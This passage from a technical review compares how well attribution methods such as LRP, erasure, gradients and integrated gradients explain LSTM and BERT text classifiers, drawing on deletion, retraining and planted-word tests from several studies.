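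The "not good" network gives the phrase a score of 5 for negative sentiment, and LRP ranks "not" (+7) above "good" (−2). Removing "not" first lowers the score to −2, and removing "good" as well brings it to 0, so A is −1. Removing "good" first raises the score to 6, and removing "not" as well brings it to 0, so A is 3. The difference Δ is 4, and the opposite ranking would give −4.

Erasure gives the two words +7 and −1, which ranks them in the same order, so it also gets 4. The test depends only on the ranking, so it cannot show which method has the sizes right.

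Erasure also has a built-in advantage on the first removal. It ranks words by the effect of removing each one alone, so no other method can choose a better first word if the test removes words in the same way and measures the same quantity. The advantage isn't guaranteed after that, because the effect of removing a second word depends on which word was removed first.

### LRP against the squared gradient

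In 2017, Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on the LSTM with 46.3% accuracy, using the 1,849 treebank test sentences with at least ten words. They ranked the words of each intact sentence with its true class as the target, then removed up to five words by setting their embeddings to zero, and tracked accuracy instead of the score. For sentences that the network had classified correctly, they removed the most relevant words first, and accuracy fell from 100%. For misclassified sentences, they removed the least relevant words first, and accuracy rose from zero.

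LRP's ranking changed accuracy fastest in both cases. The squared gradient did worse than random removal on the misclassified sentences. Its lowest values belong to words that hardly affect the network, so removing them corrects few mistakes, while random removal sometimes removes a word that caused the error. The test did not include erasure, so it shows only that LRP is better than a method that cannot show when a word counts against a class.

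### LRP against erasure on the same network

Arras and colleagues added erasure to the comparison in 2019, using the same network and sentences. This time they deleted one, two or three words from the sentence, and found that zeroing the embeddings gave similar results. They tested one version of erasure that measures the change in the target class's score and another that measures the change in its probability. They also included the four LRP rules for products, as well as contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs that separates one word's contribution to the hidden state from that of all the other words.

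They reported each result on a scale where random removal is 0 and erasure by probability is 100:

scaled result = 100 · (change − random change) / (erasure change − random change)

In the table, "supporting words" means removing the most relevant words from correctly classified sentences, and "opposing words" means removing the least relevant words from misclassified ones.

| Ranking method | Supporting words | Opposing words |
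|---|---|---|
| Erasure, by probability | 100 | 100 |
| Erasure, by score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half | −3 | 3 |

Erasure by probability has an advantage on this scale because, like the test, it removes words and records how the prediction changes, in almost exactly the same way. Arras and colleagues therefore chose it as the upper reference point. The scale also doesn't show the actual changes in accuracy, so a result of 97 does not mean accuracy fell by 97 points. With standard deviations of up to 16 for supporting words, the differences between 92, 96, 97 and 100 are too small to rank the top four methods.

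LRP seems to find opposing words only half as well as erasure by probability, but no worse than erasure by score, so the gap comes from measuring scores instead of probabilities. A mistake is corrected only when the true class overtakes the class that the network wrongly preferred, and the true class's score alone does not show how close it is to doing so.

Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a score of 1.0 and the wrong class 2.0. Removing one word raises the true class's score to 1.3 and leaves the other unchanged. Removing a different word lowers the scores to 0.8 and 0.5. Erasure by score picks the first word because removing it raises the true class's score, but the sentence stays misclassified. Erasure by probability picks the second word because removing it raises the true class's probability from 27% to 57%, compared with 33% for the first, and this corrects the mistake.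 LRP might close some of the gap if it explained the difference between the two classes' scores, but Arras and colleagues did not test this.

The choice of product rule mattered much more than the choice between LRP and erasure. Two of the four rules ranked words no better than chance. One of these is the half rule, which AttnLRP uses for products in transformers, so a rule that fails in an LSTM can still work in another kind of network.

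Arras and colleagues also used the relevances as weights to combine each sentence's word embeddings into a vector, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. LRP gave the most orderly arrangement, with neutral sentences between positive and negative ones. This is weak evidence, because they judged the plots by eye. LRP also supplied a separate weight for each embedding dimension, while erasure supplied only one per word.

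### Adding and subtracting numbers

Arras and colleagues also trained LSTMs on arithmetic, where the correct relevances are clear. Each step of the input has two slots. At two random steps, the first slot contains a number the network needs. At all other steps, the number is in the second slot and the network should ignore it. One task is to add the two needed numbers, and the other is to subtract the later one from the earlier one.

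They trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single hidden unit and 17 adjustable parameters, and kept only networks that had learned the task almost perfectly. The test sequences had 13 or 14 steps. An ideal explanation assigns all the relevance to the two numbers needed for the answer. In subtraction, the relevance of the first number should rise with its value (a correlation of +100%), and the relevance of the second should fall as its value rises (−100%).

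| Method | Addition: share on the two numbers | Subtraction: share on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation with first number | Subtraction: correlation with second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 99.95% | 99.3% | 98.5% | −99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 97.9% | −98.8% |
| Erasure | 99.8% | 25.4% | 99.0% | −69.0% |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% | −25.9% | −50.0% |
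| LRP, half | 54.1% | 42.3% | 7.7% | −28.9% |
| LRP, proportional | 18.1% | 15.0% | 3.1% | −8.4% |
| LRP, absolute | 18.0% | 15.1% | 1.2% | −23.0% |

On subtraction, the proportional and absolute rules do no better than spreading the relevance evenly over all the steps, which would put about 15% of it on the two needed numbers.

Erasure works for addition but fails for subtraction. To add the numbers, the network can sum the first slots regardless of order. To subtract them, it has to use its gates to track which came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that erasure disrupts the network because it leaves only one needed number, while every training sequence contained two. This cannot fully explain the failure, since about three quarters of erasure's relevance fell on numbers that were not needed. Blanking those numbers must also have changed the output, probably because no step in the training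 data had both slots empty.

The task is a minimum requirement for a method, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge, and passing it is weak evidence that the method can explain sentiment predictions. The correct output is a plain sum or difference, which suits gradient times input particularly well. That method passed both tasks but reached only 66 and 31 in the sentiment test.

### Networks built by hand

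LRP also fails on some tasks with known answers. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of LSTMs by hand, so their workings were known in advance. The task was to decide whether a string of the letters a to d contains one of four pairs (ab, bc, cd or dc) in that order, though not necessarily side by side. Two networks did this without error, one by counting letters and pairs and the other by simulating a finite automaton, a machine whose only memory is which of a few states it is in.

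Hao then removed the most relevant letter, recomputed the relevances, and repeated this until no pair was left. The table shows the share of each string removed, averaged over 100 strings, so lower is better.

| Ranking method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 62% | 53% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 64% | 96% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 96% |
| Integrated gradients | 48% | 95% |
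| Random | 96% | 96% |
| Best possible | 43% | 43% |

LRP and erasure performed about equally well on the counting network. On the automaton network, which clears its memory at every step, LRP did no better than chance and gave relevance only to the last letter. The signal-take-all rule would produce this result if the earlier letters affected the outcome only through the gates.

Erasure did best on the automaton network even though it sometimes highlighted irrelevant letters. Setting a letter's input to zero returns this network to its starting state, which removes the effect of all earlier letters. In "aacb", the answer is yes because an "a" comes before the "b". Zeroing the "c" leaves only the final "b" to affect the answer, which changes to no. Erasure therefore marks "c" as important, although deleting it from the string would leave "aab", for which the answer is still yes.

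A simpler network, which checks whether a string has more a's than b's, exposed another weakness of LRP. After the network reads "aabb", its memory is exactly zero, and the epsilon rule gives zero relevance to a zero value. All four letters therefore get zero relevance, though each changed the count. When Hao set the gates slightly further from fully open, the memory no longer returned exactly to zero, and these all-zero explanations became rare. A trained sentiment classifier is unlikely to balance praise and criticism this precisely, so the problem is probably uncommon in practice.

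A string with a missing letter is still a valid input for this task, unlike a sentence with a missing word, so invalid inputs do not explain LRP's poor result on the automaton network. However, the result depends on a network design that training might never produce.

### BERT on sentences and whole reviews

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compared erasure with CP-LRP and AttnLRP on two BERT classifiers, one trained on the two-class treebank and one on IMDB. You et al. erased each token by blocking the other tokens' attention to it and measured the change in the predicted class's score. They then correlated each method's relevances with these changes and ran a deletion test. The comparison also included integrated gradients and attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.

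| Method | Correlation with erasure, treebank | Δ, treebank | Correlation with erasure, IMDB | Δ, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On the treebank, CP-LRP agrees with erasure much better than AttnLRP does. You et al. attribute the gap to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the actual raw scores. When several raw scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal and the slope is a poor guide to how much would change if one word were removed. Even CP-LRP's correlation of 0.52 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the erasure scores unexplained.

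On the treebank, AttnLRP had the lower correlation with erasure but the higher Δ in the deletion test. It was better than erasure at finding the words that support the prediction, with an average score of 0.05 after the most relevant words were removed first, compared with 0.33 for erasure. Erasure did better when the least relevant words were removed first, with a score of 1.11 compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP.

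The overall differences on the treebank are too small to choose a winner. You and colleagues applied CP-LRP's treatment of attention to some layers and AttnLRP's to the rest. Switching only the first of BERT's 12 layers from CP-LRP to AttnLRP raised Δ from 0.79 to 0.98, and other mixtures gave values as low as 0.68. A lead of 0.01 or 0.05 over erasure is small compared with that variation. BERT's results on single sentences do not support Achtibat and colleagues' claim that AttnLRP outperforms existing methods, including those that alter the input, "by a large margin".

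The mixtures also weaken You and colleagues' conclusion that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. That conclusion fits the treebank results, where holding attention constant in the last six layers raised the correlation with erasure from 0.22 to 0.55, while doing so in the first six raised it only to 0.29. On IMDB, however, holding attention constant in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and doing so in the first seven raised it to 0.30.

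On IMDB, both versions of LRP beat erasure by about two to one in the deletion test. This is LRP's largest advantage in any of the comparisons, but the test was not quite fair to erasure. To save computation, You et al. removed blocks of 16 neighbouring tokens at a time, whereas the erasure scores measured the effect of removing single tokens. On the treebank, the test removed single tokens too.

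### Reviews stitched together from different sources

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, evaluated explanations with a test that does not itself remove anything. They split documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. A classifier labelled each hybrid, and the explanation method picked the word most relevant to that label. The method scored a hit if the word came from a document that really had that label. For example, if the classifier labelled a hybrid positive, the word had to come from a positive review.

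They used one collection of Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative, and another of posts from the twenty online discussion groups, sorted by topic. For each collection they trained five networks: an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler gated recurrent network), a convolutional network, and "quasi" versions of the LSTM and GRU that combine convolution with gates. They applied LRP with the same rules as in the sentiment LSTM.

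The erasure methods removed single words or windows of several neighbouring words, either by deleting them or by setting their embeddings to zero. When windows are used, a word's relevance is the average effect of removing each window that contains it. The table shows the percentage of hits on about 7,550 hybrid Yelp reviews.

| Method | GRU | Quasi-GRU | LSTM | Quasi-LSTM | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
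| LRP | 92 | 87 | 91 | 84 | 86 |
| Deleting one word | 79 | 82 | 85 | 87 | 61 |
| Deleting seven words | 92 | 88 | 91 | 91 | 70 |
| Zeroing one word | 80 | 71 | 74 | 84 | 61 |
| Zeroing seven words | 92 | 77 | 93 | 90 | 70 |
| Random word | 69 | 67 | 70 | 69 | 66 |

LRP did better than deleting single words on four of the five networks. Deleting seven-word windows roughly matched LRP on the recurrent networks and clearly beat it on the quasi-LSTM. In the topic tests, LRP scored 79% to 89% and beat seven-word deletion on all five networks, though only by 1 to 6 points.

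On the convolutional network, removing single words did worse than picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues give a likely reason for LRP's weaker results on Yelp, which may also apply here. With only two classes, a network can favour "positive" by lowering the negative score, and a method that explains only the positive score misses this. Gradient times input improved from 86% to 95% on this network when it explained the probability instead of the score. The erasure methods all used the score, so using the probability might have improved them too.

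A new method proposed by Poerner and colleagues did best in most columns. It runs the classifier on 3,000 random snippets of one to six words and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. It scored 91% to 94% on the Yelp networks, so neither LRP nor erasure was the best option for this task.

These figures are better for comparing methods than for judging any one of them, because a review's label does not apply to every sentence in it. A positive review can contain a complaint, and an explanation that correctly picks that complaint as evidence for a negative label would count as a miss. Random choice also scores about two thirds, which leaves little room for differences between methods. The hybrids are grammatical sentence by sentence but make no sense as a whole, so they are also unusual inputs for the classifier.

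### Redundancy in long reviews

The results on IMDB and Yelp may have a common cause. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, and single-word erasure underestimates the importance of repeated praise. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but several results fit it.

Suppose one block of a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", which together add tanh(4), or about 1.0, to the positive score, and another contains "fine", which adds 0.2. Removing either "superb" or "wonderful" alone lowers the score by only 0.035. If a block's importance is the sum of its words' erasure scores, the first block gets 0.07 and the second 0.2, so the block with "fine" is removed first and the score falls only from 1.2 to 1.0. LRP gives the blocks 1.0 and 0.2, so the block with "superb" and "wonderful" is removed first and the score falls to 0.2. Erasing each block as a whole would also have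 ranked that block first. For a review of 480 tokens, this would take 30 runs of the classifier, plus one for the full text, so You and colleagues could have added it to their test with little extra computation.

Poerner and colleagues also tested the methods on grammar, where the choice between a singular and a plural verb usually depends on one noun. They checked whether the word rated most relevant was the subject of the sentence. When the network chose the right verb form, LRP found the subject in 86% to 91% of cases and zeroing one word did so in 85% to 91%. Zeroing seven-word windows found it in only 63% to 65%, since a window around the subject includes its neighbours. Single-word erasure thus worked well on this task, although wider windows helped where the evidence was spread out.

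Ancona and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how well word scores predict the effect of removing a group of words. For each of about a thousand inputs, they picked 100 random groups of n features, added up the scores in each group, and correlated the sums with the actual effects of removing the groups. They then averaged the results across inputs. The correlation for erasure fell steadily as the groups grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend erasure for finding the few most important features, and prefer integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for features that act together.

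LRP's advantage over erasure on long reviews also depends on how the network handles repetition. In some ReLU networks, LRP's epsilon rule, like erasure, gives redundant praise no relevance.

### Other reasons for the different results

The treebank and IMDB tests differ in more than length. You et al. used a separately trained classifier for each collection and switched from removing single tokens to removing blocks. No study in this group compared LRP with erasure on short and long reviews while keeping the classifier and the removal method the same, so it is unknown how much of the two-to-one advantage comes from length.

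Which of the two transformer versions of LRP does better depends on the model. On IMDB reviews, CP-LRP was slightly ahead of AttnLRP for BERT, but AttnLRP was well ahead when Achtibat and colleagues tested Llama 2. The two studies also removed text in different ways, which may explain part of the reversal.

The way LRP handles gates probably explains another conflicting result. In an earlier deletion test by Ancona and colleagues on a two-class sentiment LSTM, erasure tied for first with gradient times input, and LRP did worse. Poerner and colleagues point out that this version of LRP handled the gates differently from theirs. Such a difference can have a large effect. In the 2019 sentiment test, changing only the product rule moved LRP from 97, level with erasure, to −3, level with chance.

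## Does removing words give a fair picture of the classifier?

A sentence with a word blanked out is an off-distribution input, because the training texts contained nothing like it. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the damage to the sentence rather than the loss of the word. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier gave it a 97.9% probability of being positive, which fell to 89.0% when the second comma was replaced with the padding token, so the comma would count under erasure as evidence of positive sentiment.

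Harbecke and Alt describe an extreme case, a classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. Erasing almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would change the label, so almost every word would look important. Erasing a word from a negative sentence would leave the label unchanged, so no word would look important. Both results would come from the classifier's response to bad grammar.

The objection also applies to LRP. LRP never alters the text, but most of the evidence for it on real reviews comes from deletion tests, which run the classifier on sentences with words removed.

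### Confident predictions on meaningless text

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the least important word from an input, recomputed the importances, and repeated this as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They used gradient times input to estimate the effect of each removal, and found that it picked the same words as actually removing each one. In their main experiments, the models answered questions about paragraphs or pictures, or judged how two sentences were related.

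Removing words shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 78% to 91%. Questions about paragraphs shrank to 2.3 words on average. The shortening was designed to keep the model's answers the same, but people who saw the shortened questions scored 32 out of 100, compared with 81 for people who saw the full ones.

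Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment on IMDB but give no figures. The finding is probably less damaging for sentiment, since it can be sensible to classify a review by a single word such as "superb". Training on the labelled phrases of the Stanford treebank also exposes a network to many short fragments.

Kim and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to lower a network's confidence, but these models often stayed confident on them. The damage from removing a word can therefore exaggerate or hide the word's effect, and no fixed correction would solve this.

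The word importances were also unstable. In one question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. This is a problem for deletion tests that rank the words once, on the intact sentence, and then remove several.

Feng and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by training the models further to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. The shortened questions about paragraphs then averaged 5.0 words, and people scored 52 on them. The models' accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed.

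### The choice of blank

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measured how much the loss of accuracy depends on the way one removes words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same design, on two tasks, one of them two-class sentiment on the Stanford treebank. They then used five methods to remove the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, so differences in accuracy between the methods had to come from what was left in their place.

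The two methods that lowered accuracy least were blocking attention to the removed words and replacing them with the mask token. With BERT on sentiment, setting embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than using the mask token. With RoBERTa, deleting the words lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention. Averaging over replacements suggested by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the suggestions add misleading content when much of the sentence is missing.

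These differences matter less for the 2019 LSTM comparison by Arras and colleagues, who removed at most three words per sentence, than for tests that delete most of a review.

Hase and colleagues nevertheless reject one common form of the objection. For a single trained network, they argue, the prediction clearly changed because someone replaced a word. But training has not taught the network how to respond to the replacement, so its response depends partly on accidents such as the random starting weights. People, however, expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data.

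Suppose two networks classify single words, and both give "good" a 95% probability of being positive. Neither has seen the mask token during training on this task. If one happens to give the token 50% and the other 90%, the importance of "good" is 45 points in the first network and 5 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

To remedy this, they also train the classifier on damaged texts. Each training batch contains each of its texts twice, once intact and once with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points over six tasks. It raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points, in a test on sentence pairs, and nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods.

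The training also changed the explanations' scores. On a task with yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues searched at random for words whose removal lowered the model's confidence. Confidence fell by an average of 56 points for ordinary models but only 32 for models trained on damaged texts. Some of this difference may arise because the training taught models to use other words, but the gap suggests that unfamiliar inputs can considerably inflate the results of deletion tests.

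### Replacing a word with likely alternatives

One remedy is to average the classifier's predictions over likely replacements, a method that Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues developed independently. In Kim and colleagues' example, BERT assigned a probability of 0.9% to "a" in place of the second comma and 0.2% to "not". The classifier's probability for the positive class was 97.7% with "a" and 45.7% with "not".

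Suppose BERT also gave the comma itself a 98% chance, and ignore all other candidates. The average prediction is then

(0.98 · 0.979 + 0.009 · 0.977 + 0.002 · 0.457) / 0.991 ≈ 0.978

Kim and colleagues measure importance as the fall in the base-2 log-odds. Replacing the comma with the padding token gives it an importance of 2.5, while averaging over possible replacements, weighted by their likelihood, gives it 0.07. Replacing the comma with "not" would change the prediction greatly, but "not" is too unlikely there to affect the average much.

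Over 500 explanations, words that people had labelled neutral received an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with the padding token. Kim and colleagues regard this as an improvement. It may be one, but Pham and colleagues found that the method gives low scores to predictable words whatever the classifier does with them. If p is the chance that the language model gives the original word x, the word's importance as a change in probability is

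f(x) − Σ_w p(w) · f(w) = Σ_(w≠x) p(w) · [f(x) − f(w)] ≤ 1 − p

BERT gave "stepping" a 97.9% probability in "a good stepping stone", so erasing the word can lower the classifier's predicted probability by at most 2.1 points. The word's score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised weights in the classifier. Many neutral words are also easy to predict, which could explain some of their low scores.

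The choice of language model also affects the scores. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one sentence fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier had not changed. The suggested words aren't always natural. For "forced" in "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", Harbecke and Alt's language model most often suggested "familiar", which gives "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending".

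The method is also slow. Using every candidate with at least a 0.001% chance takes an average of 791 classifier runs per word, or nearly 16,000 for a 20-word sentence. Raising the threshold to 0.1% reduces this to 33 runs per word, and the scores still correlate at 0.993 with those from the full vocabulary.

Kim and colleagues supported their method with a deletion test that replaced words with BERT's suggestions. Pham and colleagues reproduced the result, but attributed it to the test favouring erasure that replaces words in the same way, just as ordinary deletion tests favour plain deletion. Among four versions of erasure, the one using likely replacements ranked first when the test used BERT's suggestions, but last when the test deleted words. In tests that avoided this bias, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that likely replacements were better than plain deletion.

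### Retraining after the removal

Another remedy is to train a new classifier on texts with the highlighted words removed, so that it is familiar with such texts. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute explanations for all training and test images, replace the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour, and train a new model from scratch. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the explanation.

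Replacing 90% of the pixels at random lowered an image network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. After retraining on such images, the network reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images and not from a lack of information. The figures may be very different for text, where neighbouring words are less interchangeable than neighbouring pixels.

As with embedding dimensions, a retrained network can compensate for removed words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", an explanation may correctly highlight "great", but a classifier retrained without that word can learn to use "liked", making the explanation appear wrong. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* by recomputing the explanations with the new classifier after each round of removal, so the next explanation should highlight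 "liked".

They mask another 10% of the words in each round and compare the result with masking at random. If b_i is the performance after i rounds of random masking, p_i the performance after masking the highlighted words, and b_all the performance with everything masked, their summary score is approximately

score = Σ_i (b_i − p_i) / Σ_i (b_i − b_all)

A score of zero means no better than random, and 100% means that masking the first few words already did as much harm as masking everything. The table shows the results on film reviews.

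| Method | LSTM, treebank | LSTM, IMDB | RoBERTa, treebank | RoBERTa, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 16% | 30% | – | – |
| Gradient | 8% | 3% | 26% | 25% |
| Gradient times input | 28% | 28% | 19% | 17% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 33% | 33% | 35% |

The gradient is barely better than random for the LSTM on IMDB, but beats gradient times input for RoBERTa. A method's results on one kind of network are therefore a poor guide to its results on another. The comparison did not include LRP or erasure.

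A retrained classifier can also exploit the pattern of removals. If an explanation marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, and the test masks it there, "bad" remains mostly in positive reviews, and the classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of praise. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more. They also acknowledge that retraining tests a type of network on a task, not the particular classifier that someone wants to explain.

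Song, Cha and Seo raise a more basic problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; latest version at a 2026 workshop). Blurring an explanation cannot add information about the network, yet blurring explanations of image networks with a Gaussian filter improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The test seems to favour removing connected areas. On pictures of birds, a retrained network had 71% accuracy after half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% after one random rectangle of the same size was removed.

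The theoretical argument also applies to text. Retraining measures how much information about the label is left in the data, and removing the words an explanation highlights can remove that information even if the classifier didn't rely on those words. A list of common sentiment words would probably do well in such a test, even as an "explanation" of a classifier that judged reviews by actors' names. The experiments used only images, so they don't show whether highlighting whole phrases has the same advantage as blurring an image.

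### Classifiers trained to accept masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid repeated retraining by training the classifier to handle missing words. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of each text in the other half, from none to all of it. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa models trained this way did about as well on intact texts as ordinary models did, but needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data.

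Madsen and colleagues also check whether masked texts are still unlike the texts the model was trained on. They use a statistical test to compare the model's internal values for a masked text with those for randomly masked validation texts. The test can detect a mismatch but cannot prove there is none.

They then masked words in order of importance, recomputing their importance after every step. The first column of results shows how much lower performance was, on average, than with random masking, and the second shows the same result on the scale of the 2021 score.

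| Method, two-class treebank | Gap to random masking (points) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 187% |
| Erasure, with signs | 51.6 | 171% |
| Integrated gradients, with signs | 31.8 | 106% |
| Erasure, absolute values | 16.6 | 55% |
| Gradient | 12.2 | 40% |
| Gradient times input, with signs | −3.7 | −12% |

Scores above 100% are possible because the normalisation assumes that no explanation can do more harm than masking everything, but an explanation with signs can. If a positive review also contains criticism, masking only the praise leaves the criticism, and the classifier switches to the wrong label. With everything masked, its guess may still be right. The two columns imply that random masking leaves performance about 30 points above the level for fully masked texts, on average, while masking by signed erasure lowers it to about 21 points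 below that level.

Signs account for much of erasure's lead. Without them, its gap falls from 51.6 to 16.6 points, not far above the gradient's 12.2. Erasure also masks words the same way the test does, which gives it the advantage that Pham and colleagues identified. Madsen and colleagues did not test LRP, so the table is not evidence that erasure is more faithful than LRP.

This remedy is useful for someone about to train a classifier. It cannot make an existing classifier's response to masked text more meaningful, and the newly trained model may rely on different words.

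### Planted words

Explanations can also be tested without removing words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words in the training data that determined the label, then checked whether explanation methods could detect them. They trained LSTMs and BERT models on each of three datasets: the two-class treebank, IMDB and a collection of toxic comments.

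In the simplest version, a made-up word such as "#0" or "#1" indicates the label. In the second, the word indicates the label only if another special word is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two special words comes first. Adding the texts with planted words made each dataset 20% larger.

Bastings and colleagues verified that the models had learned the rules. The models were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts where only the planted words determined the label, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. A faithful explanation should therefore rank the planted words at the top. Since the models had seen such words in training, the test texts were not off-distribution in the way that sentences with blanked-out words are.

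The study compared the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the classifier's predictions on many randomly masked copies of a text. Some popular versions of these methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Details such as whether a method explained scores or probabilities could also change the results. The study did not test LRP or single-word erasure, so it does not help to choose between them, though its design would suit that comparison well.

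Madsen and colleagues (2021) consider tests with a planted word more valid than the other alternatives to retraining, but limited in scope. A model may process a review with a planted word very differently from an ordinary review. Finding a planted word such as "#0" is also easier than explaining a classification that depends on how several ordinary words combine.

Atanasova and colleagues used a wider set of criteria in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020). They compared explanations with the words that people marked as important, and measured properties such as faithfulness, consistency across the data and how well an explanation indicates the model's confidence. The explanation methods they tested included the gradient, gradient times input and guided backpropagation. According to *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over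 Text* (2022), a thesis that summarises the study, gradient-based methods did best across three tasks and three types of network.

That result does not apply to LRP, because LRP can differ greatly from a gradient in LSTMs and transformers. Agreement with people's choices also tests plausibility, not faithfulness. The conclusion conflicts with the retraining results, where the best method depended on the network and the task.

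### When the altered text is the right test

In some uses, a classifier has to judge text with missing words. A website may cut reviews off at a fixed length, or a moderator may delete an insult. The classifier's response to such text matters, however strange the text is. Feng and colleagues point out that incomplete input from users can make a model unreasonably confident, which is a fault worth finding. This argument for removing words applies better to deletion than to zeroed embeddings or padding tokens, which no user would type.

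LRP avoids unfamiliar inputs because it needs only the values from the original forward pass. In 2019, Arras and colleagues described the methods they compared as reflecting only how the model processes the text in question. But LRP's rules also rest on their own assumptions. With the epsilon rule, a word's share of the relevance depends on how far its embedding is from zero, even though zero may have no special meaning for the network.

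In the one-dimensional classifier with a positive score of 2·x, "superb" (embedding +1) and "dull" (embedding −1) have relevances of +2 and −2. If we add 1 to both embeddings and change the formula to 2·x − 2, the score of a one-word text stays the same, but the relevance of "superb" becomes +4 and that of "dull" becomes 0, with the remaining −2 assigned to the bias. The effect of erasing a word by zeroing its embedding changes in the same way, whereas replacing "dull" with "superb" raises the score by 4 in both versions.

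The objection to altered texts also matters when LRP and erasure disagree. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* treats erasure as the reference that LRP should approximate. It erases words by blocking attention, which was one of the two least damaging methods in Hase and colleagues' tests, but the BERT classifiers had not been trained on texts with blocked words. AttnLRP's low correlation with erasure may therefore come partly from how the classifiers respond to damaged text, so it cannot by itself show that AttnLRP misdescribes the original prediction.
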